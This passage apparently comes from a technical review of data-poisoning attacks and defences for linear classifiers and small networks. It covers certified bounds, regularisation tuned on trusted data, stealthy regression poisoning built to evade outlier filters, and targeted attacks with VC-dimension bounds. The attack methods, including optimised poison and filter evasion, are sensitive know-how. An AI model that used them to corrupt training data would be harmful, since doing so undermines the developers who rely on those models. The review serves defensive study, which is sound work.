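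The method needs a clean copy of the data, so a developer can use it to test a defence in advance but not to certify a model trained on data that may already be poisoned. The upper limit also fails for non-convex losses such as those of neural networks, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

### Why some data sets resist poisoning

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks on linear classifiers without a filter. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one data set, but the damage varied greatly between data sets.

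To explain the variation, the researchers looked at each data set along the direction of the clean model's weights. They measured the distance between the class averages and divided it first by the spread within the classes, and then by the range that the attacker's examples could cover. The results for support vector machines with 3% poison were:

| Data set | Clean error | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
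|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (income) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

High accuracy on clean data does not show that a classifier is robust. For the filtered version of Enron, the researchers removed the 3% of emails nearest the boundary. The resulting classifier was almost perfect on clean data but as easy to poison as before. Adult has the highest clean error in the table, but poison added little to that error. Adult's separation looks large partly because the researchers measured it only on examples that the clean model classifies correctly. It is 9.65 times the spread on those examples and 1.45 times the spread on all the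 test data.

The last column is directly related to U. In the earlier example, the class averages are 0.4 apart and the permitted range is 2. The ratio is 0.2, and the guarantee becomes useless once the poisoned fraction exceeds 0.2. By this rough test, 3% poison should overwhelm the two Enron sets and none of the others, which matches the table.

Suya and colleagues also worked out the best possible attack for a case with one feature. The values in each class follow a bell curve, the attacker can place examples anywhere between −u and u, and the classifier's weight must be +1 or −1, with any offset. The best attack needs only examples at −u with a positive label and examples at u with a negative label. These either shift the threshold or, if they are harmful enough, reverse the sign of the weight, which makes the classifier get most inputs wrong.

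When the two classes lie symmetrically around zero, the sign of the weight can flip once ε(1 + u) reaches the extra clean loss of the reversed classifier. This is the earlier limit on damage with ρ = 1 and R = u, so an attacker can reach that limit exactly. Suppose the class averages are −2 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1. Reversing the weight raises the clean loss by 2.92, so an attacker with 3% poison must be able to place examples at a distance of about 96. The error then jumps from 2.28% to 97.7%, whereas an attacker limited to shorter distances can only shift the threshold by about 0.12, which raises the error to 2.36%. If the averages are only −0.5 and 0.5, a distance of about 27 is enough to reverse the weight. The analysis doesn't cover classifiers that can also shrink their weights, as an ordinary support vector machine can.

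A defender can improve the ratios by limiting the permitted range. On Enron, Steinhardt and colleagues' filter raised the ratio of separation to range from 0.01 to 0.11, but the error still rose by 25.6 points, compared with 31.9 without the filter. Unfiltered Dogfish had a lower ratio than filtered Enron, yet its error rose by only 7.9 points. A small range was evidently not enough to protect Enron while its two classes of email overlapped so much.

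Better features can increase the separation itself. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from neural networks at different stages of training. As the networks improved, both ratios rose and poisoning did less damage. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the rise in error. The networks had learned from clean images, so the experiment doesn't cover an attacker who can also poison the feature extractor.

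Linear classifiers with bounded weights can therefore be both accurate and robust when the features place the two classes far apart relative to their spread and the attacker's reach. Small weights can then fit the clean data, and ε(1 + ρR) stays small. A wide margin can also give a stronger guarantee against malicious noise than the earlier results did. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, proves that if the data have a large margin and satisfy certain distributional assumptions, an efficient learner can tolerate a constant noise rate, which doesn't fall with the target error or the margin. Shen's algorithm reweights examples in the hinge loss to limit the influence of corrupted ones.

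### Later certificates

Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate bounds the loss on clean and poisoned data together, which can overstate the harm to clean data. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, instead search for the attack that does the most harm to the clean training data alone. Their learner penalises squared weights and sets no hard bound, but the penalty implies one. For N training examples, clean and poisoned together, the weight vector can't be longer than √(N log 2 / (2λ)), whatever the attacker does. With λ = 1 and about 1,450 examples, the limit is about 22.

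Costa and colleagues found the same contrast between data sets. With 5% poison, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on breast cancer diagnosis, 13.2 on forged banknotes and 26.0 on spam. These attacks came from a local search, so stronger ones may exist. The researchers also ran a global solver for up to an hour on each problem, but it never proved that an attack was the worst possible. With their best formulations, the upper limit on the clean loss was between 4.2% and 78.3% above the loss from the worst attack they had found. For spam with 5% poison it was 6% above, so no attack could have raised the clean loss much further.

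In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) obtained exact answers for very small problems by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. For one fixed starting point and order of the data, solving this problem completely gives the worst attack and certifies that no other attack can do more harm. On an artificial data set with 100 training examples, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels. Methods such as *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) scale to larger models by computing limits on the parameters after each training step, but these limits can be too loose to be useful. In Sosnin and colleagues' experiments, existing methods of this kind could certify only that accuracy would be at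 least 0%.

Faster computers may not be enough to close this gap. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who changes training labels to alter the classification of one test point. They proved that calculating a data set's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They instead computed upper and lower bounds on the robustness.

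## Weight penalties under attack

A defender who uses a penalty on the weights instead of a hard bound has to choose the penalty's strength, λ. Much of the disagreement over whether penalties protect against poisoning stems from how the defender chooses λ.

### How a penalty limits the effect of a few examples

The two common penalties are L2, which adds up the squares of the weights, and L1, which adds up their absolute sizes. The learner minimises one of these totals:

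L2: average loss + (λ/2) × (θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

L1: average loss + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

An L2 penalty resists movement. If something pushes the weights a distance t away from their best position on clean data, the penalty pushes back with a force that grows by λ for each unit of distance, and a convex loss on the clean data can only add to this resistance. Under the hinge loss, or the similar loss that logistic regression uses, one poisoned example pushes the weights with a force of at most R/n, where R is the greatest length of an input and n is the number of clean examples. All εn poisoned examples together push with at most εR, so

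distance the weights move ≤ εR/λ

Suppose R = 1 and the attacker adds 3% poison to a spam filter's training data. With a weight penalty of λ = 0.1, the weights move by at most 0.3, so no email's score changes by more than 0.3. Every email that the clean filter scores above 0.3 or below −0.3 keeps its label. With λ = 0.01, the limit is 3. This protects few emails, because the hinge loss is already zero once an email's score passes 1 on the correct side, so training pushes few scores beyond 3.

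Raising λ helps only up to a point, because it also shrinks the clean scores. Once λ is so large that every score lies between −1 and 1, the weights are proportional to the average of y·x, as they were under a very tight weight bound. Doubling λ then halves every score, with or without poison, and changes no predicted labels.

An L1 penalty pushes each non-zero weight towards zero with the same force λ, whatever the weight's size. A weight stays at zero unless the data push it with a force greater than λ, so the learner drops weak features. But a small change in the data can cause a large change in the weights. Suppose two words always occur together, and a spam filter needs a combined weight of 2 for them. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1, so one poisoned email that contains only the first word may shift all the weight to the second. The L2 penalty is twice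 as large for 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1, so it keeps the weights close to equal.

### Choosing λ during an attack

In 2015, Xiao and colleagues found that attackers could greatly raise the error of linear classifiers trained with either penalty, but the researchers kept λ the same however much poison the attacker used. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) argues that keeping λ fixed makes penalties look weaker than they are, because a defender can respond to poison by changing λ.

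Their defender has a trusted set, a small collection of examples known to be clean, and uses it only to choose λ. The attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and even the trusted set, but can't alter the trusted set. The two sides play the following game:

min over λ of [ max over poison D_p of the loss of θ̂ on the trusted set ]

where θ̂ minimises the penalised loss on the poisoned training data. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. To judge any choice of poison or λ, the attacker or defender has to work out which classifier the learner would produce.

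The trusted set is essential for choosing λ. Developers usually choose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and tests the classifier on it. If the training data are poisoned, the held-back parts are too, and cross-validation may favour a λ that fits the attacker's labels.

A small example shows why the best λ depends on the poison. The researchers drew 16 training points for each of two classes from bell-shaped clouds whose centres were 6 units apart. The best possible straight line misclassifies about 3% of such points. They then added one mislabelled point, which the attacker could place anywhere in a square that extended 9.5 units from the middle in each direction. Without a penalty, this one point could swing the boundary of a logistic regression a long way. With an L2 penalty of strength 20, the boundary shifted only slightly, and the error stayed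 much the same wherever the point was. (The researchers write the strength as e^λ, so their λ for this penalty is about 3. Here λ always means the strength itself.)

The best λ, calculated for each position of the poisoned point, was much larger where the point would do most harm to an unpenalised classifier. However, the defender had an unusually large number of trusted points, 64 to protect a training set of 32.

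For real data, the researchers search for the poison and λ together. The attack starts with copies of randomly chosen training images, gives them the wrong labels, and puts them in place of clean images. It then repeats three steps between 120 and 180 times:

1. Train the classifier from its starting weights, using the current poison and λ.
2. Work backwards through the training steps to calculate how a small change in each poisoned pixel, and in λ, would affect the loss on the trusted set.
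3. Change the pixels to raise that loss and λ to lower it, keeping both within their permitted ranges.

The search handles 350 poisoned images at a time, which for the smaller images means adjusting 274,400 pixel values at once. It then holds those images fixed, resets λ and starts on the next 350. Finding the best attack is computationally intractable in general, and this search may stop at one that is only locally best, so a real attacker could conceivably do more damage than the experiments show.

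### Four ways to set the penalty

In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) ran this attack on three tasks, distinguishing handwritten 0s from 8s (MNIST), trousers from pullovers (Fashion-MNIST), and aeroplanes from frogs (CIFAR-10). Each task had 5,000 training images and 500 trusted images (1,000 for CIFAR-10). The attacker replaced up to 1,750 of the training images, or 35%. At 35%, the general limit of 2η for an attacker who replaces examples is 70%, which guarantees nothing, so any protection has to come from the particular data and learner.

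The researchers compared four ways of setting λ for logistic regression, and optimised a separate attack against each. The results, averaged over ten random splits of the data, followed the same pattern on all three tasks:

| Penalty | Error without attack | Error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises sharply |
| λ tuned on clean data | Low | Rises sharply |
| Very large fixed λ | Higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
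| λ relearned on the trusted set | About the same as with no penalty | Rises moderately, and ends close to the very large λ |

Tuning λ on clean data gave almost no protection. Cross-validation then selects the penalty that best prevents ordinary overfitting, which can be far smaller than the one needed to resist poison. The very large λ, which for L2 was 1,000 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, kept the classifier fairly steady under attack but underfitted the clean data, so accuracy suffered even without an attack.

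The relearned λ avoided most of this drawback because it was small when there was no poison. It grew as the attacker added more, then levelled off. It probably levelled off because, beyond a certain strength, a larger λ mainly shrinks all the scores together, which raises the loss on the trusted set without making the poison less influential. As expected, the weights grew with the amount of poison when there was no penalty, and the relearned penalty counteracted this growth.

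The 2021 experiments gave similar results for L2. They used handwritten digits, T-shirts and pullovers, and photographs of dogs and fish. With a relearned λ, the error levelled off even as the attacker added more poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that organisations that train on untrusted data should readjust their penalties regularly, because a value that suited earlier data may be too weak for new data.

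L1 penalties reduced the damage about as much as L2 penalties did, even though L1 doesn't make the weights stable in general. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the trusted set, which lets the defender reject any λ that leads to a bad classifier. But a defender with 500 clean images could train on those alone, and the attacker could then do nothing. Koh and colleagues make the general point that a defender who can collect enough trusted data no longer has a poisoning problem. The relearned penalty is worthwhile only if adding the untrusted images, up to 35% of which are poisoned, produces a better classifier than training on the trusted images alone. Results from the four settings can't show whether it does.

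### Penalties in neural networks

The same study attacked small neural networks with two hidden layers. The network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had 25,393 parameters and the one for CIFAR-10 had 198,785, respectively about 32 and 65 times as many as logistic regression on the same images. The researchers gave the network new random weights each time they updated the poison, so that the attack would not depend on one set of starting weights.

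Without a penalty, the networks' error again rose sharply under attack. A large fixed λ kept the error stable but raised it when there was no attack. The relearned λ allowed only a moderate rise under attack and gave a lower error than either alternative when there was no attack, so in this case the restriction did not reduce clean accuracy. At high levels of poison, it did slightly worse than the large fixed λ, which the researchers attribute to their search settling on a suboptimal λ.

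Penalties made a bigger difference to the networks than to logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the networks' greater capacity, which gives an attacker more ways to change the decision boundary. The attack that Lu and colleagues reported did less damage to networks than to logistic regression, perhaps because it was too weak to exploit the extra capacity.

The researchers also let each layer have its own λ. This barely changed the error, but it gave some indication of which layers the poison affected most. As the attacker added poison, λ rose faster in the second and output layers than in the first. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the first layer's λ began to rise faster once about 20% of the data was poisoned, and under the strongest attacks the layers looked more alike. The later layers therefore seem more vulnerable, at least to moderate attacks. The evidence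 is indirect, since it relies on the defender's choice of λ to measure how strongly the attack affects each layer.

### The size of the trusted set

With no penalty, a larger trusted set led to a higher test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and made little difference on Fashion-MNIST. The error rose because the attacker in these experiments could also see the trusted set. An attacker who designs poison against a small trusted set may overfit to it, so the poison does less harm to new images.

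When the defender relearned λ, a smaller trusted set gave a lower error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but a higher one on CIFAR-10. Relearning λ reduced the damage at every trusted-set size the researchers tried, especially under strong attacks. A defender who can keep the trusted set secret should do better than these results imply, because the attacker would have to design the poison against other data.

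### Which features the classifier relies on

A linear classifier's largest weights show which features matter most, and some developers use them to decide which features to keep. Attackers can exploit that decision directly. The attack here was meant only to raise the error, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also checked whether it changed which features mattered most.

They took the k features with the largest weights before and after the attack, counted the number r that appeared in both lists, and corrected for the overlap expected by chance. With d features in total, the resulting score, known as Kuncheva's consistency index, is

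(r × d − k²) / (k × (d − k))

The score is 1 if the lists are identical and about 0 if they overlap no more than random lists would. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so two random lists of 40 pixels would share about two. If the lists before and after an attack share 20 pixels, the score is 0.47.

Consistency fell on every task as the poison increased, meaning that the poisoned classifiers relied more on pixels that had mattered little before. It fell furthest without a penalty. A large fixed λ preserved the original features best, and L2 preserved them better than L1. The relearned λ generally came in between, because the defender had chosen it to reduce error rather than to keep the features stable. A developer who uses the weights to select or explain features may therefore want a stronger penalty than one who cares only about accuracy.

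### When a stronger penalty does harm

Koh and colleagues found the opposite effect on the Enron spam data. They designed three attacks, each adding 3% poison, against a support vector machine with an L2 penalty of λ = 0.09. They then kept the poison fixed and varied the defender's λ between 0.009 and 0.9. When the defender also discarded emails far from their class average, the test error generally rose with λ. One attack raised the error to at least 18% at λ = 0.09 but left it below 10% at λ = 0.009. Another worked almost regardless of the penalty, and still produced a 22% error at λ = 0.009.

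Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe this as evidence that a stronger penalty can make outlier detectors less effective. But the detector discarded exactly the same emails at every λ, because distances from the class averages don't depend on the classifier's weights. The results differed because the learner responded differently to the poison that got through.

Koh and colleagues explain that a strongly penalised classifier can't fit both the clean and the poisoned emails, so it compromises and gets more of the clean ones wrong. A weakly penalised classifier has more room to fit both. The Enron data have 5,116 features and only 4,137 clean training emails, so a linear classifier can often give the poisoned emails the attacker's labels and still classify the clean ones correctly. In this case, restricting the class removes classifiers that could have fitted the poisoned emails while misclassifying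 few clean ones.

A stronger penalty had a different effect on a filter that trains a classifier on all the data and then discards the emails the classifier fits worst. Koh and colleagues had built their poison to fit well under a classifier with λ = 0.09. A larger λ changed the classifier so that some of the poison no longer fitted well, and the filter could catch it. However, one of the three attacks at first became more effective as λ increased. The effect of a penalty thus depends on the kind of filter used with it, and a developer would have to test the two together.

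The conflict with the image experiments probably has several causes. Koh and colleagues kept the poison fixed while λ changed, whereas Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed a new attack for each setting. Koh and colleagues' poison also had to pass a filter, which ruled out the most extreme examples, where limiting influence with a penalty is most useful. Enron's two classes also overlap far more than trousers and pullovers do. Koh and colleagues point to a 2019 study by Demontis and colleagues, who used images, no filter and only about 500 training examples, and found that weaker penalties made attacks more effective.

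Carnerero-Cano and colleagues left combining a relearned penalty with an outlier filter to future work. On data like Enron, a trusted set might well lead the defender to choose a smaller λ, since the method doesn't assume that a larger penalty is better. The evidence on backdoors is also mixed. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports that penalising gradients makes backdoors less effective but always reduces accuracy, while *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that stronger regularisation tends to make them more effective when about 1% of the data is poisoned.

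### Stealthy poison in regression

The same London group later studied regression, where the model predicts a number, such as a house price or the interest rate on a loan. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) first tuned an L2 penalty by cross-validation on clean data. The resulting λ was small and had almost no effect, so they set it to zero for the main experiments. This agrees with their earlier finding that clean data give a defender little reason to choose a protective penalty. They didn't test whether relearning λ on trusted data would have helped.

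The study does show why a defender might not want to rely on filters alone. Its attacker maximises

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

where α lies between 0 and 1, and the risk depends on how the poisoned points sit relative to a model trained on clean data. A low α produces points that look ordinary and do less damage each. The researchers tested these attacks on four data sets, with up to 45% poison. One of the filters, TRIM, repeatedly keeps the points that the model fits best and retrains on them. When the poison lies close to the clean data, TRIM can discard genuine points and keep the poison. At α = 0.1, most filters produced a higher error than no defence at all. Part of the harm may come from the researchers' decision to make the filters discard 40% of the data, in preparation for the heaviest attacks.

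DUTI, a method that uses a trusted set to find suspicious training points, performed better on most of the datasets. It did poorly on Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted examples.

BayesClean, the researchers' own defence, needs no trusted set and uses a penalty in a different way. It assumes before training that the weights are probably close to zero, which has the same effect as an L2 penalty, and estimates the strength of that assumption from the training data, poison included. The model then gives a range of plausible values for each prediction, and BayesClean discards points too far outside it. Poison that is inconsistent with the clean data widens the range, so the number of discarded points adapts to the data and the defender doesn't have to guess how much poison there is. BayesClean did better than most other filters once the poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data,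 even when the attacker tried to avoid detection.

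## Targeted attacks and VC dimension

An attacker with a single target can use the whole poisoning budget on it and prepare different poison for each new target. Against such an attacker, the VC dimension d affects the achievable error as well as the amount of data the learner needs.

### A separate attack for each test point

Hanneke and colleagues and Chornomaz and colleagues study the same game:

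1. A training set of n examples and one test example (x, y) come independently from the same source.
2. The attacker sees all of them and replaces up to ηn of the training examples.
3. The learner trains on the result without knowing x. It loses if its classifier gives x any label other than y.

The learner's error under attack is the probability that it misclassifies a test point after the attacker has poisoned the training set. A targeted attacker can choose a different poisoned training set for each test point, whereas an indiscriminate attacker has to choose one for all of them.

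In the earlier threshold classifier example, suppose the true threshold is 0.5 and the attacker can replace 10 of the 1,000 evenly spaced clean examples (η = 1%). An indiscriminate attacker can cause an error of 2η, or 2%, for example by moving the learner's threshold to 0.52. A targeted attacker can move the threshold up for some targets and down for others, so 4% of inputs are vulnerable.

Now suppose a classifier can have up to ten boundaries, with the label changing at each. If the label at the far left is fixed, this class has VC dimension 10. An indiscriminate attacker still can't make the classifier mislabel more than about 2% of inputs, because moving two boundaries takes twice as many replacements as moving one. A targeted attacker only has to move the boundary nearest the target, so if the true rule has ten well-separated boundaries, 40% of inputs are vulnerable.

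### Rare inputs and majority votes

Hanneke and colleagues proved that the lowest error a learner can guarantee in the realizable setting is Θ(dη), meaning proportional to dη up to constant factors. If the attacker replaces 0.1% of the examples, dη is 1% for d = 10 and 50% for d = 500. As with indiscriminate attacks, collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker still controls the same share of it.

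A spam filter with 10,000 training emails, of which the attacker can replace 10, shows why no learner can do better. Most of the mail is of one kind, and the rest consists of d − 1 rare newsletters. Each newsletter makes up 0.05% of mail, or about five training emails, and the class can label the newsletters in any combination. When the target is one of these newsletters, the attacker can relabel every copy of it. If the filter follows the labels on those copies, the attacker gives them the wrong label. If it ignores them, it has to guess, because the other newsletters provide no information about this one, and it is wrong half the time.

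The nine newsletters make up 0.45% of mail when d = 10, but when d = 500 there are 499 newsletters making up about 25%, all of it vulnerable. An indiscriminate attacker with the same budget could relabel only about two newsletters at once. Hanneke and colleagues use this construction to derive a lower bound of dη/32, up to a ceiling of 1%. The bound also holds for learners that make random choices the attacker can't see.

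Their upper bound comes from a learner that splits the training set into about 7ηn blocks, trains a classifier on each, and takes a vote among the classifiers. In the spam example, this gives 70 blocks of about 143 emails. Ten replaced emails can affect at most ten of the 70 classifiers, so the attacker can't reverse the vote on any email that fewer than a sixth of the classifiers would mislabel without the attack.

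In the realizable setting, a good learner with m clean examples has an expected error of at most d/(m + 1), which is at most 7dη for blocks of this size. Without the attack, the classifiers would therefore mislabel at most 7dη of emails on average, and at most six times that share of emails would be mislabelled by a sixth or more of the classifiers. So the error under attack is at most 42dη.

Smaller blocks produce more voters, so the attacker can spoil a smaller share of them, but each voter learns from less data. When d = 500, a voter with 143 emails has far too few to learn from, and the bound d/(m + 1) is above 1. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general version of this trade-off, in which the more clean examples a task needs, the fewer poisoned ones any defence can tolerate.

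The constants 42 and 1/32 differ by a factor of more than 1,300. For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the two bounds place the best guarantee between 0.03% and 42%. Hanneke and colleagues didn't try to optimise the constants and leave closing the gap as an open problem. The rate is therefore more useful for judging how damage grows with d than for predicting the damage to a particular filter.

### Classifiers outside the class

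A proper learner always returns a member of H, while an improper one may return something else. The voting method is improper. For example, three straight lines that vote on each point produce a boundary with corners, which no single straight line can match. In this result, H limits what the true rule might be, but the developer deploys a classifier outside H. That classifier may also be slower to run, since every voter has to classify each email.

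Hanneke and colleagues also give a proper method for linear classifiers, or half-spaces. It replaces the vote with a single linear classifier that agrees with the majority wherever the majority is large enough. If the class has VC dimension d, there is always a linear classifier that matches the vote on every point where fewer than 1/d of the voters dissent.

This requirement weakens the guarantee. The method must now prevent the attacker from spoiling even a small fraction of 1/d of the voters, so it needs about d times as many blocks, each about d times smaller. Each voter's error rises to the order of d²η, and the larger majority adds another factor of d, giving a final bound of 20d³η. Leaving out the constants, with η = 0.1% and straight lines in the plane (d = 3), the rate is 2.7% for the proper learner and 0.3% for the improper one. With d = 10, the rates are 100% and 1%. Nobody has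 shown that the extra factors of d are necessary, since the only lower bound for proper learners is the general one, which is linear in d.

### Guarantees for individual predictions

In the example with ten boundaries, 60% of inputs were too far from any boundary for the attacker to affect. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) shows how a learner can identify such inputs. The learner returns a fraction with each label, and guarantees that the label is correct if the true rule belongs to H and the attacker replaced no more than that fraction of the training set.

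For a new email, the learner finds the fewest training mistakes made by any classifier in H that calls the email legitimate, and the fewest made by any that calls it spam. Suppose these numbers are 3 and 41. If the email were really spam, the true rule would make at least 41 mistakes on the training set. The true rule makes no mistakes on clean data, so the attacker would have had to replace at least 41 examples. The label "legitimate" is therefore guaranteed to be correct if the attacker replaced at most 40.

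Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner can give such guarantees for more inputs. A learner can guarantee its label for an input against poisoning of a share η of the training data only if the true rule agrees on that input with every classifier in H that differs from it on at most 2η of the clean training examples. A smaller class contains fewer such classifiers, so it allows guarantees for more inputs. But if the restriction excludes the true rule, the learner can attach a guarantee to a wrong label.

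The share of inputs without a guarantee can be much smaller on ordinary data than in the example of the rare newsletters. For linear classifiers through the centre of a ball, with inputs spread evenly over the ball, this share is at most about 2πη√d when the training set is large. With η = 0.1%, the bound is 2% for d = 10 and 14% for d = 500, so it still grows with d, but only as the square root.

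Inputs also differ in how hard they are to attack. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that the usual practice of averaging success rates over randomly chosen targets is misleading, because it mixes easy targets with hard ones.

A very flexible class allows no guarantees. If two classifiers in H fit the training set perfectly, but one labels the email spam and the other labels it legitimate, the learner has to abstain. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, address this by making the guarantee depend on the complexity of the true rule. In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a line and complexity is the number of times the label changes along it. If the training set contains no poison, the learner can guarantee the label "positive" for their test point as long as the true rule has fewer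 than nine changes. If three training examples may be poisoned, the true rule must have fewer than four changes. If six may be poisoned, the learner can't guarantee either label.

The user has to judge how complex the true rule could be, which amounts to choosing a restriction after training. Blum and Saless also proved a bound for the case where the true rule has c changes and the attacker adds b examples. If the changes aren't too close together, about (b + 1)c/α clean examples are enough to guarantee the labels of all but a share α of inputs, ignoring logarithms. For a training set of n examples, α is then roughly c × b/n, which has the same form as dη.

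### The difficulty of measuring robustness

Balcan and colleagues' calculation is efficient only if the learner can efficiently find the classifier in H with the fewest mistakes. For linear classifiers, the calculation is the NP-complete problem that Gupta and colleagues studied. They define a data set's robustness for a given test point as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the label the attacker wants. This number equals the fewest mistakes made on the original labels by any linear classifier that gives the test point that label.

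The proof turns a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. Vertex cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. In the poisoning problem, each point becomes a word and the classifier is a spam filter without an offset. The training set contains one legitimate email for each of these words, containing only that word. For each link, it contains a spam email with the two linked words and the word "offer". The attacker wants the filter to accept an email that contains only "offer".

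"Offer" must then have a negative weight, so at least one word in every linked pair needs a positive weight. The email consisting of that word alone now looks like spam, so the attacker has to relabel it. Relabeling the linked emails instead never saves any changes. The smallest number of changes therefore equals the size of the smallest set of words that includes at least one from every pair. An efficient way to compute robustness would also solve vertex cover, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

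RobustRange, a program by Gupta and colleagues, finds a lower bound on robustness by dividing the training set into small parts, solving each part exactly and summing the results. It finds an upper bound by adding many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, training a classifier, and counting how many of the original labels that classifier gets wrong.

On 1,404 images of handwritten 0s and 4s, the program found a 0 that a linear classifier could label as a 4 after the attacker changed two labels. The average upper limit on this data set was about 11 labels. But when the researchers changed the labels and trained new classifiers, the test point received the attacker's label 17% of the time on average. Robustness in this sense depends on whether a suitable classifier exists in H, and training may produce a different one.

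The measure can also make a data set look safer than it is. It counts labels that even the best linear classifier gets wrong without an attack, so the number may be high only because linear classifiers fit the data badly. On loan applications, for instance, the average upper limit was almost a third of the training labels. The same problem affects comparisons between classes of different sizes. In four of five text collections, classifiers with 768 features had lower average upper limits than classifiers with 300. This is what one would expect of a larger class, but the reason may only be that the 768 features fitted the clean labels better.

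The lower limits were mostly inconclusive, averaging less than one label on 11 of the 15 data sets. They were more useful for some individual test points. On census data, the program proved that for each of about 5% of test points, changing the prediction would require changing more than 500 training labels.

### Disputed labels and the poisoned coin

In the agnostic setting, even the best classifier in H makes mistakes, for example because people disagree about what counts as spam. Hanneke and colleagues reduce the problem to guessing a coin toss. The training set records n tosses of one coin, which may be biased. The learner has to guess the next toss, but the attacker sees it first and changes up to ηn of the recorded tosses. In the spam example, the coin is a newsletter, and each toss is one recipient's choice whether to mark it as spam.

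A learner that knew the bias would always guess the more likely side. Its error, written OPT, would be the probability of the other side. Any learner's excess error is its error minus OPT.

Suppose the coin is fair, the training set has 10,000 tosses, and the attacker can change 100 of them. Without an attack, a learner that guesses the more common side has an error of 50%. The number of heads usually falls within about 100 of 5,000, so the attacker can almost always produce whichever majority it wants, which raises the learner's error to about 98%.

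Other deterministic learners have the same weakness. A sensible learner guesses heads if every recorded toss was heads and tails if every one was tails. As the coin's bias varies from always tails to always heads, the probability that the learner guesses heads changes smoothly from 0 to 1, so at some bias it is exactly one half. A theorem by Michel Talagrand shows that at this bias, changing slightly more than √n tosses is almost always enough to switch the guess.

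Hanneke and colleagues state this result as an error of at least twice OPT, while Chornomaz and colleagues state it as an error close to 1. Hanneke and colleagues' proof establishes the stronger statement, that for every deterministic learner there is a coin on which the attacker can force an error within about 1/n of 1. Since OPT is at most one half, this error is also at least about twice OPT.

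Deterministic learners can still succeed on some tasks. Hanneke and colleagues constructed one whose error is at most C × OPT + O(dη) for every source of data, where OPT is the error of the best classifier in the class and C is a constant that must be at least 2. This bound is useful when OPT is close to zero, but it gives no meaningful guarantee when the labels are nearly fair coin flips, because OPT is then close to 1/2 and C × OPT is close to 1 or larger.

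A learner can protect itself by using a random sample of the tosses. Suppose it picks 100 of the 10,000 tosses and guesses the majority among them. On average, the attacker will have changed only one of these 100, and one toss rarely decides the majority. The learner's error on a fair coin is then about 58%, compared with 98% when it uses all the tosses. In general, a random sample of about 1/η tosses keeps the excess error on the order of √η.

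No learner can do much better. If a learner performs well without an attack, its probability of guessing heads must rise steeply, say from near 0 to near 1, as the coin's bias towards heads goes from 40% to 60%. Of the ten two-percentage-point steps in this range, at least one must raise the probability by about 10 points. If the true bias is in the middle of that step, an attacker with η = 1% can make the data look as if they came from either end of it. The attacker makes heads look less common when the next toss is heads and more common when it is tails. This adds about 5 points to the learner's error, half the rise over that step. For other values of η, the same argument gives an excess error of order √η.

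A class of VC dimension d can contain d such coins, each with its own bias. Each coin accounts for only 1/d of the training set, so an attacker who concentrates on one can change a share dη of its tosses. The excess error is then of order √(dη). If the attacker chose the biases in a pattern, a learner might infer one coin's bias from the others, so Chornomaz and colleagues draw each bias independently at random.

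### Choosing a classifier at random

Sampling a few tosses works for a coin, but a general learner trained on a small sample may change its classifier completely when one example changes. Chornomaz and colleagues instead use a sampling method from differential privacy, a field that studies how to keep a computation's output from depending much on any one person's data. For a class of m classifiers, the learner selects each h with

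probability proportional to exp(−t × training error of h), where t = √(ln m / η)

An attacker who replaces a share η of the examples can change each classifier's training error by at most η, and so its probability of being selected by at most a factor of exp(2tη). A smaller t makes the selection more stable but less accurate, since the average training error of the selected classifier can exceed the lowest in the class by up to (ln m)/t. With 1,000 classifiers and η = 0.1%, t is about 83. The attacker can then change each probability by at most 18%, and the average training error is at most 8.3 percentage points above the lowest.

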